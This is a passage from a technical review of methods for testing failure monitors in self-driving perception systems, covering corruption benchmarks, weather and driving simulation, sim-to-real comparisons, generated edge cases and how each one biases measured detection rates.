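The adjustment made a large difference. One of the new sets was ImageNetV2, which other researchers built by repeating the process used to collect ImageNet's original test images. Among 78 ordinary networks, standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Among networks with special training or additional data, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Brightness and Gaussian blur predicted some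 natural changes better than other corruptions did, but networks trained on those two corruptions did not gain substantial effective robustness on newly collected data sets.

The low correlation does not contradict the high one that Agnihotri and colleagues found for snow, because ImageNetV2 contains unaltered photographs rather than pictures of bad weather. For the example car, the low correlation suggests that performance on corrupted images is a poor predictor of errors on ordinary-looking ones, and those errors may account for many of the car's dangerous failures.

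Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues disputed the general conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr as a natural counterpart to the artificial blurs. Every method that improved results on ImageNet-C also improved them on these photographs. They also collected 30,000 paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Training on distorted images from two methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, reduced a network's error rate on the renditions from 63.9 to 53.2 percent and barely changed its error rate on ordinary photographs. Taori and colleagues confirmed that this combination had substantial effective robustness on the renditions.

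Adding distorted training images helped little when the test images came from a new country. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network to recognize types of shop from storefronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada. Its error rate was 27.2 percent on new images from those countries and 56.7 percent on images from France. The best method of adding distorted images reduced the error rate on French images only to 55.4 percent. None of the methods they tested helped with every kind of natural change.

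To explain the conflicting results, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) suggested in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that gains on artificial corruptions carry over to natural ones that affect the image in similar ways, and probably not to dissimilar ones. The two earlier groups used different artificial and natural images, so their artificial corruptions may also have differed in how similar they were to the natural ones. Mintun and colleagues' evidence comes from data augmentation, which adds altered copies of images to the training set. They did not test natural images.

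One study combined nine basic alterations, such as shifts, rotations and colour changes, into 512 augmentation schemes and trained a network with each. It measured how each augmentation and each test corruption changed the activity in the last hidden layer of a separate network, then recorded the distance between the corruption and the closest example that the augmentation produced. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the trained networks usually made fewer errors when this distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6 between distance and error rate.

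The researchers also built a new suite of ten corruptions, chosen to be unlike the original 15 but about as hard for a network with ordinary training. The table compares error rates on the two suites.

| Training | Original suite | Dissimilar suite | Improvement over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points, then 1.1 |
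| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points, then 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points, then 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed almost equally on the original suite, but Patch Gaussian lost most of its advantage on the new, dissimilar suite. Five robust networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline on it, so the new suite was probably not harder in general.

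### Tuning on the test corruptions

A monitor can gain a misleading advantage in the same way if its developer trains it on a suite of corrupted images, or uses them to set the alarm threshold, and then measures its detection rate on the same suite. In the bias formula, this could raise the synthetic detection rates sᵢ without changing the natural rates nᵢ.

Hendrycks and Dietterich warned that training a network directly on their corruptions would lead researchers to overestimate its robustness. They asked researchers to disclose such training and supplied four more corruptions for use during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter on the lens and changed colour saturation. Mintun and colleagues consider these four too similar to the 15 main corruptions to show whether a method works on dissimilar ones.

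Excluding the exact test corruptions from development is therefore not enough. In one experiment by Mintun and colleagues, networks trained on overlaid, shifted copies of images did much better than the baseline on motion blur, which no network had trained on, because such copies resemble blur. Including the test corruption in a small share of training images can also be enough to improve results. When the researchers trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error rate on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

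The pedestrian detector may have the same advantage. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness. If the detector was trained on images with artificial noise, it will make fewer errors on the noisy test images, and the suite may underestimate how often the detector fails in service.

Mintun and colleagues recommend dividing corruptions into dissimilar development and test sets, just as developers divide images. The standard suite has only 15 types, so both sets will be small. A developer could, for instance, tune a monitor on noise and blur, then test it on frost, droplets and glare. Once the developer adjusts the monitor in response to that test, the test corruptions become tuning data too, and the next test needs new ones.

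## Simulating weather and driving scenes

Weather simulators account for the distance to each object, unlike the artificial fog in a corruption suite. The simplest ones use physical laws to add weather to real recordings. Others use a network trained to translate clear images into rainy ones. A driving simulator generates the whole scene and the car's motion, so a developer can see whether a missed pedestrian leads to a collision.

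### Fog on camera images

The standard equation for fog gives each pixel a new value I:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the pixel's value in the clear photograph. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera from distance d, β is the density of the fog, and A is the brightness of the light the fog scatters into the camera. *SynFog* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calculates visibility as 2.996/β, the distance at which t falls to 5 percent.

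With β = 0.02 per metre, visibility is 150 metres. A pedestrian in a dark coat (brightness 0.1) standing directly in front of a pale wall (0.9) differs from it by 0.8 without fog. Fog adds the same amount of scattered light to both, so the difference shrinks in proportion to t, to 0.72 at 5 metres, 0.29 at 50 metres (37 percent of the original contrast) and 0.04 at 150 metres (5 percent).

An engineer can look up how often fog with a given visibility occurs on the car's routes, but not how often a given severity level in a corruption suite occurs there.

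*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) applied such a simulation to the Cityscapes photographs and produced five foggy versions, each with one constant β. The method needs the distance to every pixel. According to *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019), inaccurate distances cause visible artifacts like those in the foggy Cityscapes images.

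Xie and colleagues point out that the equation also cannot properly represent several light sources, such as headlights and street lamps, or the light that nearby objects reflect into the fog. A test set made this way will therefore lack failures caused by oncoming headlights turning the fog around a pedestrian white. The equation leaves out camera noise too, which increases as fog gets denser.

To include these effects, Xie and colleagues calculated how light scatters through a virtual scene, then simulated a camera's lens, sensor and image processing. They checked the result by photographing a chart of 24 colours in a mist-filled glass chamber 1.5 metres long, while a laser measured the density of the mist. As the mist thickened, the colours in their simulated images followed the same trends as those in the photographs, unlike the colours from the standard equation. Because the test used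 a colour chart in a small chamber, it is weak evidence about how a pedestrian 80 metres away would look in fog.

They also tested their images indirectly, using photographs of real foggy roads. They trained one version of a fog-removal network on images from their detailed simulation and another on the same scenes with fog from the standard equation. They used each version to remove fog from the photographs, then ran an object detector on the results. On one collection of photographs, the detector's average precision was 69.7 percent with the detailed simulation and 59.7 percent with the standard equation. On another collection, it was 55.3 percent with both.

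Developers judge fog simulators by how the fog looks, by pixel comparisons or by the effect on a detector, and these methods can disagree. *Into the Fog* (2024) found in a study of 48 people that patchy fog looked more realistic than uniform fog in videos but not in still images. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) compared two simulators based on the same optical model and attributes the differences that viewers noticed mainly to how each simulator estimated distances and the fog's brightness.

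*FogDrive* (2026) found that two common measures of pixel similarity do not capture the features a vehicle detector relies on. One method of removing fog produced images that differed greatly from the clear originals but had the strong contrast that detectors use.

### Rain, and lidar in fog and snow

Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, added rain to real street photographs at rates from 5 to 200 millimetres per hour. Most raindrops are too small or too far away for a camera to show individually. They calculated that in rain of 50 millimetres per hour, only 1.24 percent of drops cover at least one pixel. Their program therefore first adds a fog-like haze that thickens with distance.

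For larger drops, the program simulates how each one falls and picks a streak of suitable size from a database. It stretches the streak to fit the drop's path, colours it with light from the surroundings and blurs it if the drop would be out of focus. Finally, it restores the photograph's average brightness, because a camera normally adjusts its exposure under a dark sky.

This method adds streaks of falling rain but leaves out wet surfaces, reflections, clouds and drops on the lens. Tremblay and colleagues examined real rainy images from nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings, and found dark skies and blurred drops on the lens but no visible falling rain. A drop on the lens can cover the same part of the view for many frames, so it may hide a pedestrian for longer than a passing streak would.

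They also ran the same networks on real and simulated rain. In real rain, an object detector's average precision was roughly half its value in clear weather. The error of Monodepth2, a network that estimates distances from images, rose by 19 percent, from 2.96 to 3.53. In simulated rain at 200 millimetres per hour, its error was three times as high as in clear weather. The real rain may have been much lighter, but the nuScenes dataset does not record how hard it rained, so the simulated rain can't be set to the same intensity.

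A lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a light pulse. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) models how fog would have changed recordings made in clear weather. Fog multiplies the strength of the echo from an object at distance R by exp(−2αR), where α is the rate at which fog absorbs and scatters the light, and the 2 accounts for the pulse crossing the fog twice. If α is 0.02 per metre, the echo from a pedestrian 50 metres away is about 14 percent as strong as it would be in clear weather.

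The droplets also return a faint echo. If this echo is stronger than the pedestrian's, a lidar that keeps only the strongest echo will report a point in empty air and miss the pedestrian. In real fog, such false points appear mainly where the beam meets no solid object nearby, for example over an open field but not in front of a hillside. The model reproduces this pattern.

The model assumes equally dense fog everywhere. It also needs figures for how strongly the fog weakens and reflects the pulse, which visibility alone may not determine. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) calculated these figures from droplet sizes instead. This changed a detector's scores markedly in strong simulated fog, but the two methods gave comparable results in moderate fog.

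A later snow model by Hahner and colleagues places individual flakes in the path of each beam and also simulates wet ground. Neither this model nor the earlier one covers spray from the vehicle ahead.

### Translating clear images into rainy ones

A network trained on examples can learn the general look of a rainy street, including the clouds and wet roads that the physical model omits. Because nobody can photograph the same moment in both sunshine and rain, Tremblay and colleagues used CycleGAN, a method that learns from two unmatched collections of images. It trains one network to turn clear images into rainy ones and another to turn them back, and penalizes both networks when an image converted one way and back differs from the original.

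Sixty-seven people rated how realistic the rain looked on a scale from 0 to 1. Real photographs scored 0.77, translated images 0.68 and physically rendered ones 0.44. Translated images with rendered streaks added scored 0.52.

The translated images looked convincing despite some physical errors. One showed the reflection of a pole on a street where no pole stood. The network also blurred whole images, whereas real rain blurs only distant parts of the scene. Its training photographs had drops on the lens, and it had not learned to separate them from the street behind. Developers also cannot choose the amount of rain, so they cannot use this method to find the rainfall at which a monitor stops working.

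Translation raised Monodepth2's error only slightly, as real rain did. That does not establish that the network made the same mistakes in both.

A monitor might react to the translation rather than to the rain. If it flags unfamiliar images, the translation's uniform blur could trigger an alarm on a failure that the monitor would miss in real rain. The original labels also remain valid only if the translation neither adds nor removes pedestrians.

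### Simulating the whole drive

In a driving simulator such as CARLA, a game engine renders the camera's view, the network processes it, and a physics model moves the car before the engine renders the next view. The car's actions therefore affect the next image, which can't happen with a recording. A network that misses a pedestrian in one frame may recover in time, while a series of small steering errors may take the car off the road. Ferreira and colleagues describe a comparison in which simulated drives revealed safety violations that tests on separate images had missed.

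A simulator can also repeat a drive with and without the monitor, as in Terrosi and colleagues' study of falling coverage. The developer can then count the crashes the monitor prevents and its unnecessary interventions.

However, developers have to specify everything that happens in the scene. If they add rain to the images but do not reduce the tyres' grip, the car will brake as if the road were dry. Simulated pedestrians will not run for shelter, and drivers will not slow down, unless programmed to. The table gives examples of failures that each method is likely to miss.

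| Method | Often left out | Failures missing from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Physical fog | Headlight glare, denser patches, camera noise | The network misses a pedestrian in the glow of oncoming headlights |
| Physical rain | Drops on the lens, wet-road reflections, spray | A drop hides a pedestrian for several seconds |
| Learned translation | Correct reflections, a known amount of rain | The network mistakes a reflection on the wet road for a person |
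| Full simulation | Real sensor noise, mechanical delays, natural reactions to weather | A pedestrian runs into the road to escape the rain |

### The same car in simulated and real tests

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a one-sixteenth-scale electric car with a simulated copy of the car and its 11-metre track. They tested three neural network designs that steer by camera, training one network of each design on simulated images and another on real ones. All six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the road.

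The researchers then applied 19 kinds of image corruption, each at five severities, to the camera images while the cars were driving. Across three designs, this produced 285 pairs of laps, each pair with one simulated lap and one real lap.

| Outcome | Simulated laps | Real laps |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the road | 88 | 79 |
| Left the road but recovered | 45 | 15 |
| Left the road and did not recover | 152 | 191 |

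The overall failure rates were close, at 69 percent in simulation and 72 percent on the real track, but many pairs of simulated and real laps had different results. Stocco and colleagues scored each lap by the type of failure and how early it happened. The scores matched in 165 pairs (58 percent), the real car did worse in 76, and the simulated car did worse in 44.

The simulated and real cars also differed in which image changes caused failures. When the researchers altered brightness, contrast or colour saturation, the car stayed on the road in 18 of 45 simulated laps but only 7 of 45 real ones. When they reduced the image resolution, the real car did slightly better, with 35 successful laps against 30 in simulation. A developer who used the simulator to estimate the share of each failure type would therefore have underestimated the share caused by changes in light and colour.

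The study also measured the networks' uncertainty, which a monitor could use as a signal, by running each network several times on the same image with different randomly chosen neurons switched off and recording how much the steering angle varied. In normal driving, uncertainty was higher on the real car than in the simulator for all three network designs, although the difference was negligible for one. A monitor whose alarm threshold was set in the simulator would probably raise more false alarms on the real car.

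Stocco and colleagues then considered 86 tests that the simulated car had passed, 25 of which the real car failed. They used the uncertainty measured in simulation to predict these failures. With the median as the threshold, they flagged 21 of the 25 failures, along with 21 of the 61 tests that the real car passed. If the tests were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 65 to 94 percent. The result suggests that simulation can help choose which tests to repeat on a real track. It does not measure how well a monitor works on the real car, because the uncertainty came from the simulated one.

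Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, added two test settings between simulation and reality. In the first, a real model car drives on a real track but receives only simulated sensor data. In the second, mixed reality, the car uses its own sensors, and a program inserts virtual objects into their data. They tested a network that steers by camera and a system that detects obstacles by lidar and then plans a path. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or outside the lane.

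| System and test | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on and after a turn | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, obstacles on and after a turn | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The camera-based system failed five times in simulation and three times in reality, but no test caused a failure in both. A developer who evaluated a monitor on the simulated failures would not have tested it on the kinds of failure that happened in reality.

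To find the cause of the lidar-based system's failures, the researchers gave it the true positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight real runs, which showed that perception errors had caused the failures. The simulated lidar data had been too clean to produce those errors.

Mixed reality reproduced the number of failures in every test. It preserves the real sensors' noise, and hitting a virtual obstacle cannot damage the car. But the developer still needs a car and a track. The comparison also included only a few indoor runs with a model car.

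Companies that cannot afford a simulator built for their own car can combine general-purpose ones. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) call such simulators "digital siblings". They generated thousands of roads, grouped them by the number and sharpness of the turns, and tested three lane-keeping networks on them in two simulators. For each group, they multiplied the failure rates from the two simulators. For example, if a car drove off 50 percent of the roads in one simulator and 40 percent in the other, the combined rate would be 20 percent.

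The study compared these rates with results from a third simulator, which imitates a specific model car. The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.71, and in four of six cases the combination did better than either simulator alone. Because the reference was also a simulator, the study did not directly test agreement with a physical car.

Multiplication also removes every failure that occurs in only one simulator. This helps a developer decide which physical tests to run first, but it makes the method less suitable for estimating coverage, because a natural failure may depend on a detail that only one simulator includes.

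*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) transferred driving networks trained in CARLA to a real, full-size car. Before the road tests, the researchers replaced the networks' view of the scene in CARLA with a noisier one estimated from a single camera. The best network then completed only eight of 30 drives. It was still the best of those tested, and the researchers report the same ranking on the real car. As with corrupted images, a ranking can stay the same even when absolute performance changes greatly.

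Monitors have received less attention in such comparisons. *EvoEye* (2026) uses simulation to improve a monitor that predicts safety violations from a driving system's internal signals. The researchers warn that these signals may be distributed differently in a real vehicle, which could make the predictions less accurate. They call for validation on real driving data.

Developers can also create a condition physically. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested a monitor on a drone that uses a network to detect people at a landing site. They made 12 flights, all but the first over mannequins, and varied the height, speed and camera angle. For the last flight, they blurred the image by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The failures are still artificial, but the light passes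 through a real lens and sensor. This method is practical for reproducing a dirty lens but not dense fog, which developers can't schedule.

### Credibility requirements for simulation

Manufacturers who want to use simulation as evidence for approval have to show that it is credible. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires an assessment of the complete set of simulation tools, called the virtual toolchain. The assessment covers what the toolchain can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what skills its users need, and whether it suits the conditions in which the car will drive. The UN regulation on automated driving systems takes a similar approach.

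The EU rules require manufacturers to document where their input data come from, check the software for errors and examine how strongly the results depend on uncertain inputs. Manufacturers must also compare the output with physical tests, using measures of agreement that suit the intended purpose.

The measure used to compare simulated and real driving is critical when testing a monitor. In the experiment by Stocco and colleagues, the steering angles of the simulated and real cars did not differ significantly, but the networks' uncertainty did. A toolchain could therefore pass a comparison of steering angles and still give the wrong detection rate for a monitor that relies on uncertainty.

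To justify a coverage figure from simulation, a developer would need to recreate real failures in the simulator and run the monitor on both versions. The monitor would have to detect the same failures in both, early enough for the car to stop and with a similar rate of false alarms. None of the driving comparisons described here tested a monitor this way.

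## Generating edge cases

Corruption suites and weather simulators apply conditions that a developer has chosen, and a good network handles many of them correctly. An edge-case generator searches for inputs on which the network fails. It can produce hundreds of apparent failures for one network, but some of the images could never occur. Others are not failures, because the search changed what the image shows and the network's new answer is right. The type of search also affects how confident the network is in its wrong answers, and therefore how easily a monitor detects them.

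### Ways to find or invent failures

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often invisible to a person, that makes a network classify it differently. An attack program typically calculates which pixel changes would lower the probability of the correct class, applies them, and repeats until another class becomes the most probable. Some pixel-based generators make coarser changes. DeepXplore, for instance, covers part of the image with random pixels or brightens all of it.

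In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) consider such images more relevant to security than to ordinary testing, because similar changes rarely occur outside the laboratory unless a camera malfunctions. Researchers still often test monitors on them because free software can produce thousands.

A search can also vary the settings of a scene. In a driving simulator, a program could change a pedestrian's starting point and walking speed, keep the scenes where the car came closest to hitting the pedestrian, and vary those again. The correct answer is always known because the program placed the pedestrian. But the search can only find scenes that the simulator's settings allow. DeepJanus applies the same idea to handwritten digits by converting each digit to a vector drawing and moving its control points.

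Generative models remove the need for such settings. After training on many images, they can turn a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a new image. A small change to the vector can alter an object's pose, style or colour while keeping the image natural-looking. According to *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), researchers have increasingly moved to these methods.

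### One search, step by step

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, built a generator that searches through latent vectors. It takes the classifier under test, a starting vector and the correct label of the image that this vector produces. It discards the image if the classifier already gets it wrong so, as with mutants, every failure starts from an image that the classifier handles correctly.

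The program tries to minimize

f(x) = p(correct class) − p(most probable other class)

where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to a class for image x. If a classifier gives "pedestrian" 0.80 and "post" 0.15 for an image of a pedestrian, f is 0.65. If the probabilities change to 0.45 and 0.50, f is −0.05 and the classifier is wrong.

The search starts with 25 slightly altered copies of the vector and repeats these steps:

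1. The generative model turns the 25 vectors into images, and the program calculates f for each.
2. The program keeps the ten vectors with the lowest values.
3. It creates 15 new vectors by joining the beginning of one to the end of another and adding random noise. If the best value of f has not changed since the last round, it doubles the noise.
4. It limits each number to the range seen when the generative model was trained, to avoid unrealistic images.

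The search stops as soon as f is negative for any image, and returns that image and the number of rounds. If it finds none, it stops after 250 rounds. The procedure does not measure how likely the image is to occur or how dangerous the error would be.

### Valid inputs and correct labels

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human expert can confidently assign it one of the task's labels. An unrealistic picture of a dog can therefore be a valid test for an animal classifier. But a scene that counts toward a coverage figure for a car must also be one the car could encounter.

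The original label must also still be right. Suppose a search turns images of the digit 5 into 100 images that a classifier reads as other digits. In 60 of them, the digit really has become a 3 or a 6, and the classifier reads it correctly. A monitor flags 36 of the 40 real errors and six of the 60 correct outputs. If all 100 images are counted as errors, its detection rate appears to be 42 percent, although it caught 90 percent of the real errors.

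To find out how often this happens, Riccio and Tonella ran five generators on classifiers for handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Each generator produced 100 failures for each digit task, starting from images of a 5, and 20 for ImageNet, starting from images of a pizza. Two of the 220 assessors judged each image, and the researchers set aside images on which the two disagreed about validity. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of images that were valid, followed by the percentage of valid images that kept their label.

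| Generator | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81, 92 | 77, 79 | 90, 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100, 99 | 96, 50 | 100, 95 |
| Sinvad | Latent vector | 100, 58 | 90, 9 | 60, 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | Generative model's early layers | 99, 54 | 81, 46 | 100, 100 |
| DeepJanus | Vector drawing | 100, 93 | 61, 9 | Not tested |

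Only about 8 percent of Sinvad's house numbers were both valid and correctly labelled, although they looked convincing. On average, 38 percent of the valid house numbers kept their label. The results for ImageNet are less certain because each generator produced few images, and the assessors agreed on only half of Sinvad's.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers found that generated failures are more likely to be invalid when the network performs well. This matters for cars, because their pedestrian detectors should be good enough that few easy failures are left to find.

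Checking every image by hand is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators. Both use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and reject images that it rebuilds badly. The validators matched human judgments in 78 percent of cases. They rejected many readable digits from DeepXplore because the background was not completely black, but accepted every ImageNet picture, including those people could not recognize. Neither validator checks whether the label is still right.

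Filtering with an autoencoder can also bias a monitor's results. SelfOracle, one of the two validators, began as an anomaly detector for self-driving cars. If a developer discards every image that an autoencoder reconstructs badly and then tests a monitor based on the same principle, the test set no longer contains the failures that the monitor would detect most easily.

Newer generative models have not removed the problem. Maryam and colleagues compared three kinds of generative model in their search, and two people again judged each failure. The table shows the results with the larger of two starting step sizes for Stable Diffusion, which creates images by gradually removing noise.

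| Task | Misclassified images | Judged valid by both people | Valid with the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Small photographs | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Only 162 of these 429 apparent failures, or 38 percent, met both conditions. Larger steps produced more failures but not always more usable ones. For house numbers, a starting step ten times as large raised the number of misclassified images from 66 to 95 but cut usable ones from 15 to 4.

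### Edited images and world models

Diffusion models can also edit an existing image. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, used three editing methods to give a driving simulator new weather, seasons and surroundings. One method follows a written instruction, such as "change season to autumn". Another, called inpainting, keeps the pixels of the road and repaints everything else. The third repaints the surroundings, then refines the whole image so the parts fit together.

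An edit can widen the road or bend it to the left, making the original steering direction wrong. The researchers therefore had a separate network mark the road in the original and edited images, and discarded edits in which the two shapes differed too much. Between 52 and 99 percent of the edited images were valid, and inpainting did best. In 108 simulated drives, four lane-keeping systems failed 600 times, 20 times as often as under the simulator's own conditions.

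This check suits lane keeping because it covers only the road. A developer testing a pedestrian detector would also have to preserve the people in the image, since inpainting as described would paint over them. The edits also leave the tyres' grip unchanged, even on a snowy road.

Requirements that nobody can state precisely may be impossible to check automatically. For this reason, *RBT4DNN* (2025), which generates test images from written requirements, examined random samples by hand.

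A world model generates the whole drive and responds to the car's actions. In *BirdDreams* (Dobler, 2026), a model from Nvidia and the Korean university KAIST also makes other traffic react to the car. The robotaxi operator Waymo built its world model on Genie 3, a general Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's engineers can change a simulation by describing it in words, moving other road users or choosing a different path for the car. Their examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume and a flooded street with floating furniture.

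Waymo's model produces both camera images and lidar data. Waymo trained it further to turn what it had learned from ordinary video into lidar measurements, including for situations its cars have never observed, so the company has no recordings of its own to check those measurements against. It considers simulations converted from real dashcam videos the most realistic. Its account gives no figures for how often generated scenes are invalid, or how often the car's failures in simulation also happen on real roads.

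Baresi and colleagues kept a conventional simulator's physics because they considered the physics learned by earlier driving generators too unreliable for testing collisions. Waymo's model is newer and much more capable, but developers still need evidence that its generated vehicles brake and skid like real ones.

Generating a type of scene also does not cover every way a car can fail in it. In May 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could not avoid flooded parts of the road, and in June it recalled 3,871 because some could drive into closed construction zones. The Chinese trade column 具身研习社 (2026) argues in *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* that such scenes were certainly present in training, but that speed, traffic and temporary signs can combine in new ways. One car may overlook the closure, while another recognizes it but prioritizes avoiding a different hazard. A monitor that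 checks only perception could catch the first failure but not the second.

### How the search affects the detection rate

Even if every generated failure is valid and correctly labelled, the search may select failures that are unusually easy or hard to detect. Many monitors use the confidence margin, which is the probability of the network's chosen class minus that of the runner-up. Maryam and colleagues' generator stops when another class becomes slightly more probable than the correct one. If it returns an image with f = −0.02, the margin is at most 0.02, so a monitor that flags small margins will catch the error.

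In *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020) measured this effect by running four adversarial attacks on four image classifiers, using 9,000 correctly classified images for each. In 15 of the 16 combinations of attack and classifier, the margin separated adversarial from unaltered images with an AUROC of at least 0.968. The exception was the DeepFool attack on an ImageNet classifier, with an AUROC of 0.794.

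For one of the networks, ResNet-20, the average margin was 0.945 on unaltered images but between 0.005 and 0.096 on adversarial ones. Two testing tools that alter images at random produced errors with average margins of 0.39 to 0.57. A random change can lower the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.10 in one step, whereas an attack that reduces it gradually may stop at 0.49.

Zhang and colleagues then wrote KuK, a program that searches for confident errors. It first lowers the margin until the network makes a mistake, then raises the margin while keeping the answer wrong. Finally, it runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and looks for errors that persist. It accepts an error only if the margin is above 0.7 and the answer changes in fewer than 40 percent of these runs.

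KuK also generates other unusual combinations, such as correct answers with low confidence. Together, these images reduced the average success rate of existing defences against adversarial images by 35 percent. On one network, 97.5 percent of them got past one defence, compared with 5.5 percent of ordinary adversarial images. Zhang and colleagues call the images uncommon because existing tools rarely produce them, but say similar ones could be widespread in the real world.

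The resulting error in a coverage figure can be large in either direction. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the margin is below 0.3, and 60 percent of a network's natural failures have margins that low, so real coverage is 60 percent. Measured coverage would be close to 100 percent on failures from an attack that stops just after the answer changes, and zero on failures that all have margins above 0.7.

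### Images with two correct labels

Some failures occur because the image does not contain enough information. A shape at dusk might be a person or a post, and even an expert could not tell which from the photograph. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) call an image truly ambiguous if more than one class has a nonzero probability of being correct. They distinguish such images from those that merely confuse a particular network.

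Ambiguous images are scarce in ordinary test sets. The researchers looked at the 300 images, out of 10,000 handwritten digits, on which a standard classifier was least certain, and considered only 18 potentially ambiguous. They therefore developed AmbiGuess, which generates ambiguous images, and described it again in a journal version, *Generating and detecting true ambiguity* (2023).

AmbiGuess trains an autoencoder on two classes at a time, such as 3 and 8. The training places the latent vectors of the 3s in one region and those of the 8s in another, with a gap between them. Decoding vectors from the gap produces images that combine features of both digits. Another network, trained alongside the autoencoder, estimates the probability of each class, so an image's label might be 55 percent "3" and 45 percent "8". For the test set, AmbiGuess discards images whose two probabilities differ by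 more than 0.25.

The method does not use the network under test or any monitor, so it avoids the selection bias of a search guided by confidence. Mukhoti and colleagues filtered their earlier collection of ambiguous digits with two techniques for predicting errors. Weiss and colleagues warn that this filtering could make the images easier or harder for monitors that work in a similar way.

The generated test sets contained 10,000 ambiguous images of digits and 10,000 of clothing. The classifiers trained on both ordinary and ambiguous images, so that the test images would be ambiguous without being unfamiliar. The classifiers chose the more probable label for only 53 percent of the ambiguous digits, but had it among their top two answers for 98 percent. For clothing, the figures were 51 and 94 percent.

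The researchers then tested 16 monitors on four kinds of difficult input: ambiguous images, adversarial images from four attacks, corrupted images, and invalid images. For the invalid images, they gave clothing to the digit classifiers and digits to the clothing classifiers. They used four network designs and trained each five times. The table gives the average AUROC for seven of the monitors. AUROC here is the probability that a monitor gives a difficult image a higher alarm score than an ordinary one. Each cell lists the result for digits first, then clothing.

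| Monitor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy (how evenly the output spreads probability over the classes) | 0.97, 0.92 | 0.79, 0.61 | 0.78, 0.72 | 0.79, 0.74 |
| Deep ensemble (the same measure, averaged over 20 networks) | 0.97, 0.89 | Not tested | 0.83, 0.77 | 0.84, 0.66 |
| Dissector (whether earlier layers support the final answer) | 0.95, 0.88 | 0.79, 0.68 | 0.76, 0.72 | 0.79, 0.75 |
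| DSA (distance of internal activity from training examples) | 0.48, 0.31 | 0.93, 0.85 | 0.87, 0.85 | 0.98, 0.90 |
| MDSA (a faster distance measure) | 0.31, 0.32 | 0.94, 0.86 | 0.87, 0.83 | 0.98, 0.95 |
| LSA (how rare the internal activity was in training) | 0.17, 0.16 | 0.78, 0.75 | 0.73, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.86 |
| Autoencoder (how badly it rebuilds the image) | 0.62, 0.53 | 0.95, 0.80 | 0.84, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.49 |

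Monitors that use output probabilities detected ambiguity best but were usually worse on the other inputs. DSA and MDSA did well on adversarial, corrupted and invalid images, but gave most ambiguous images lower alarm scores than ordinary ones. This is partly due to the experiment's design, because these monitors detect unfamiliar activity and the training data already contained ambiguous images.

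The autoencoder detected clothing given to a digit classifier almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on digits given to a clothing classifier. An autoencoder that had learned to rebuild complex pictures of clothing could also rebuild the simpler digits. The automatic validators probably accepted Sinvad's meaningless ImageNet pictures for a similar reason.

The adversarial results depend on the strength of the attack. Weiss and colleagues point out that a stronger attack could bring the probability of the wrong class close to 100 percent and make monitors that use output probabilities useless.

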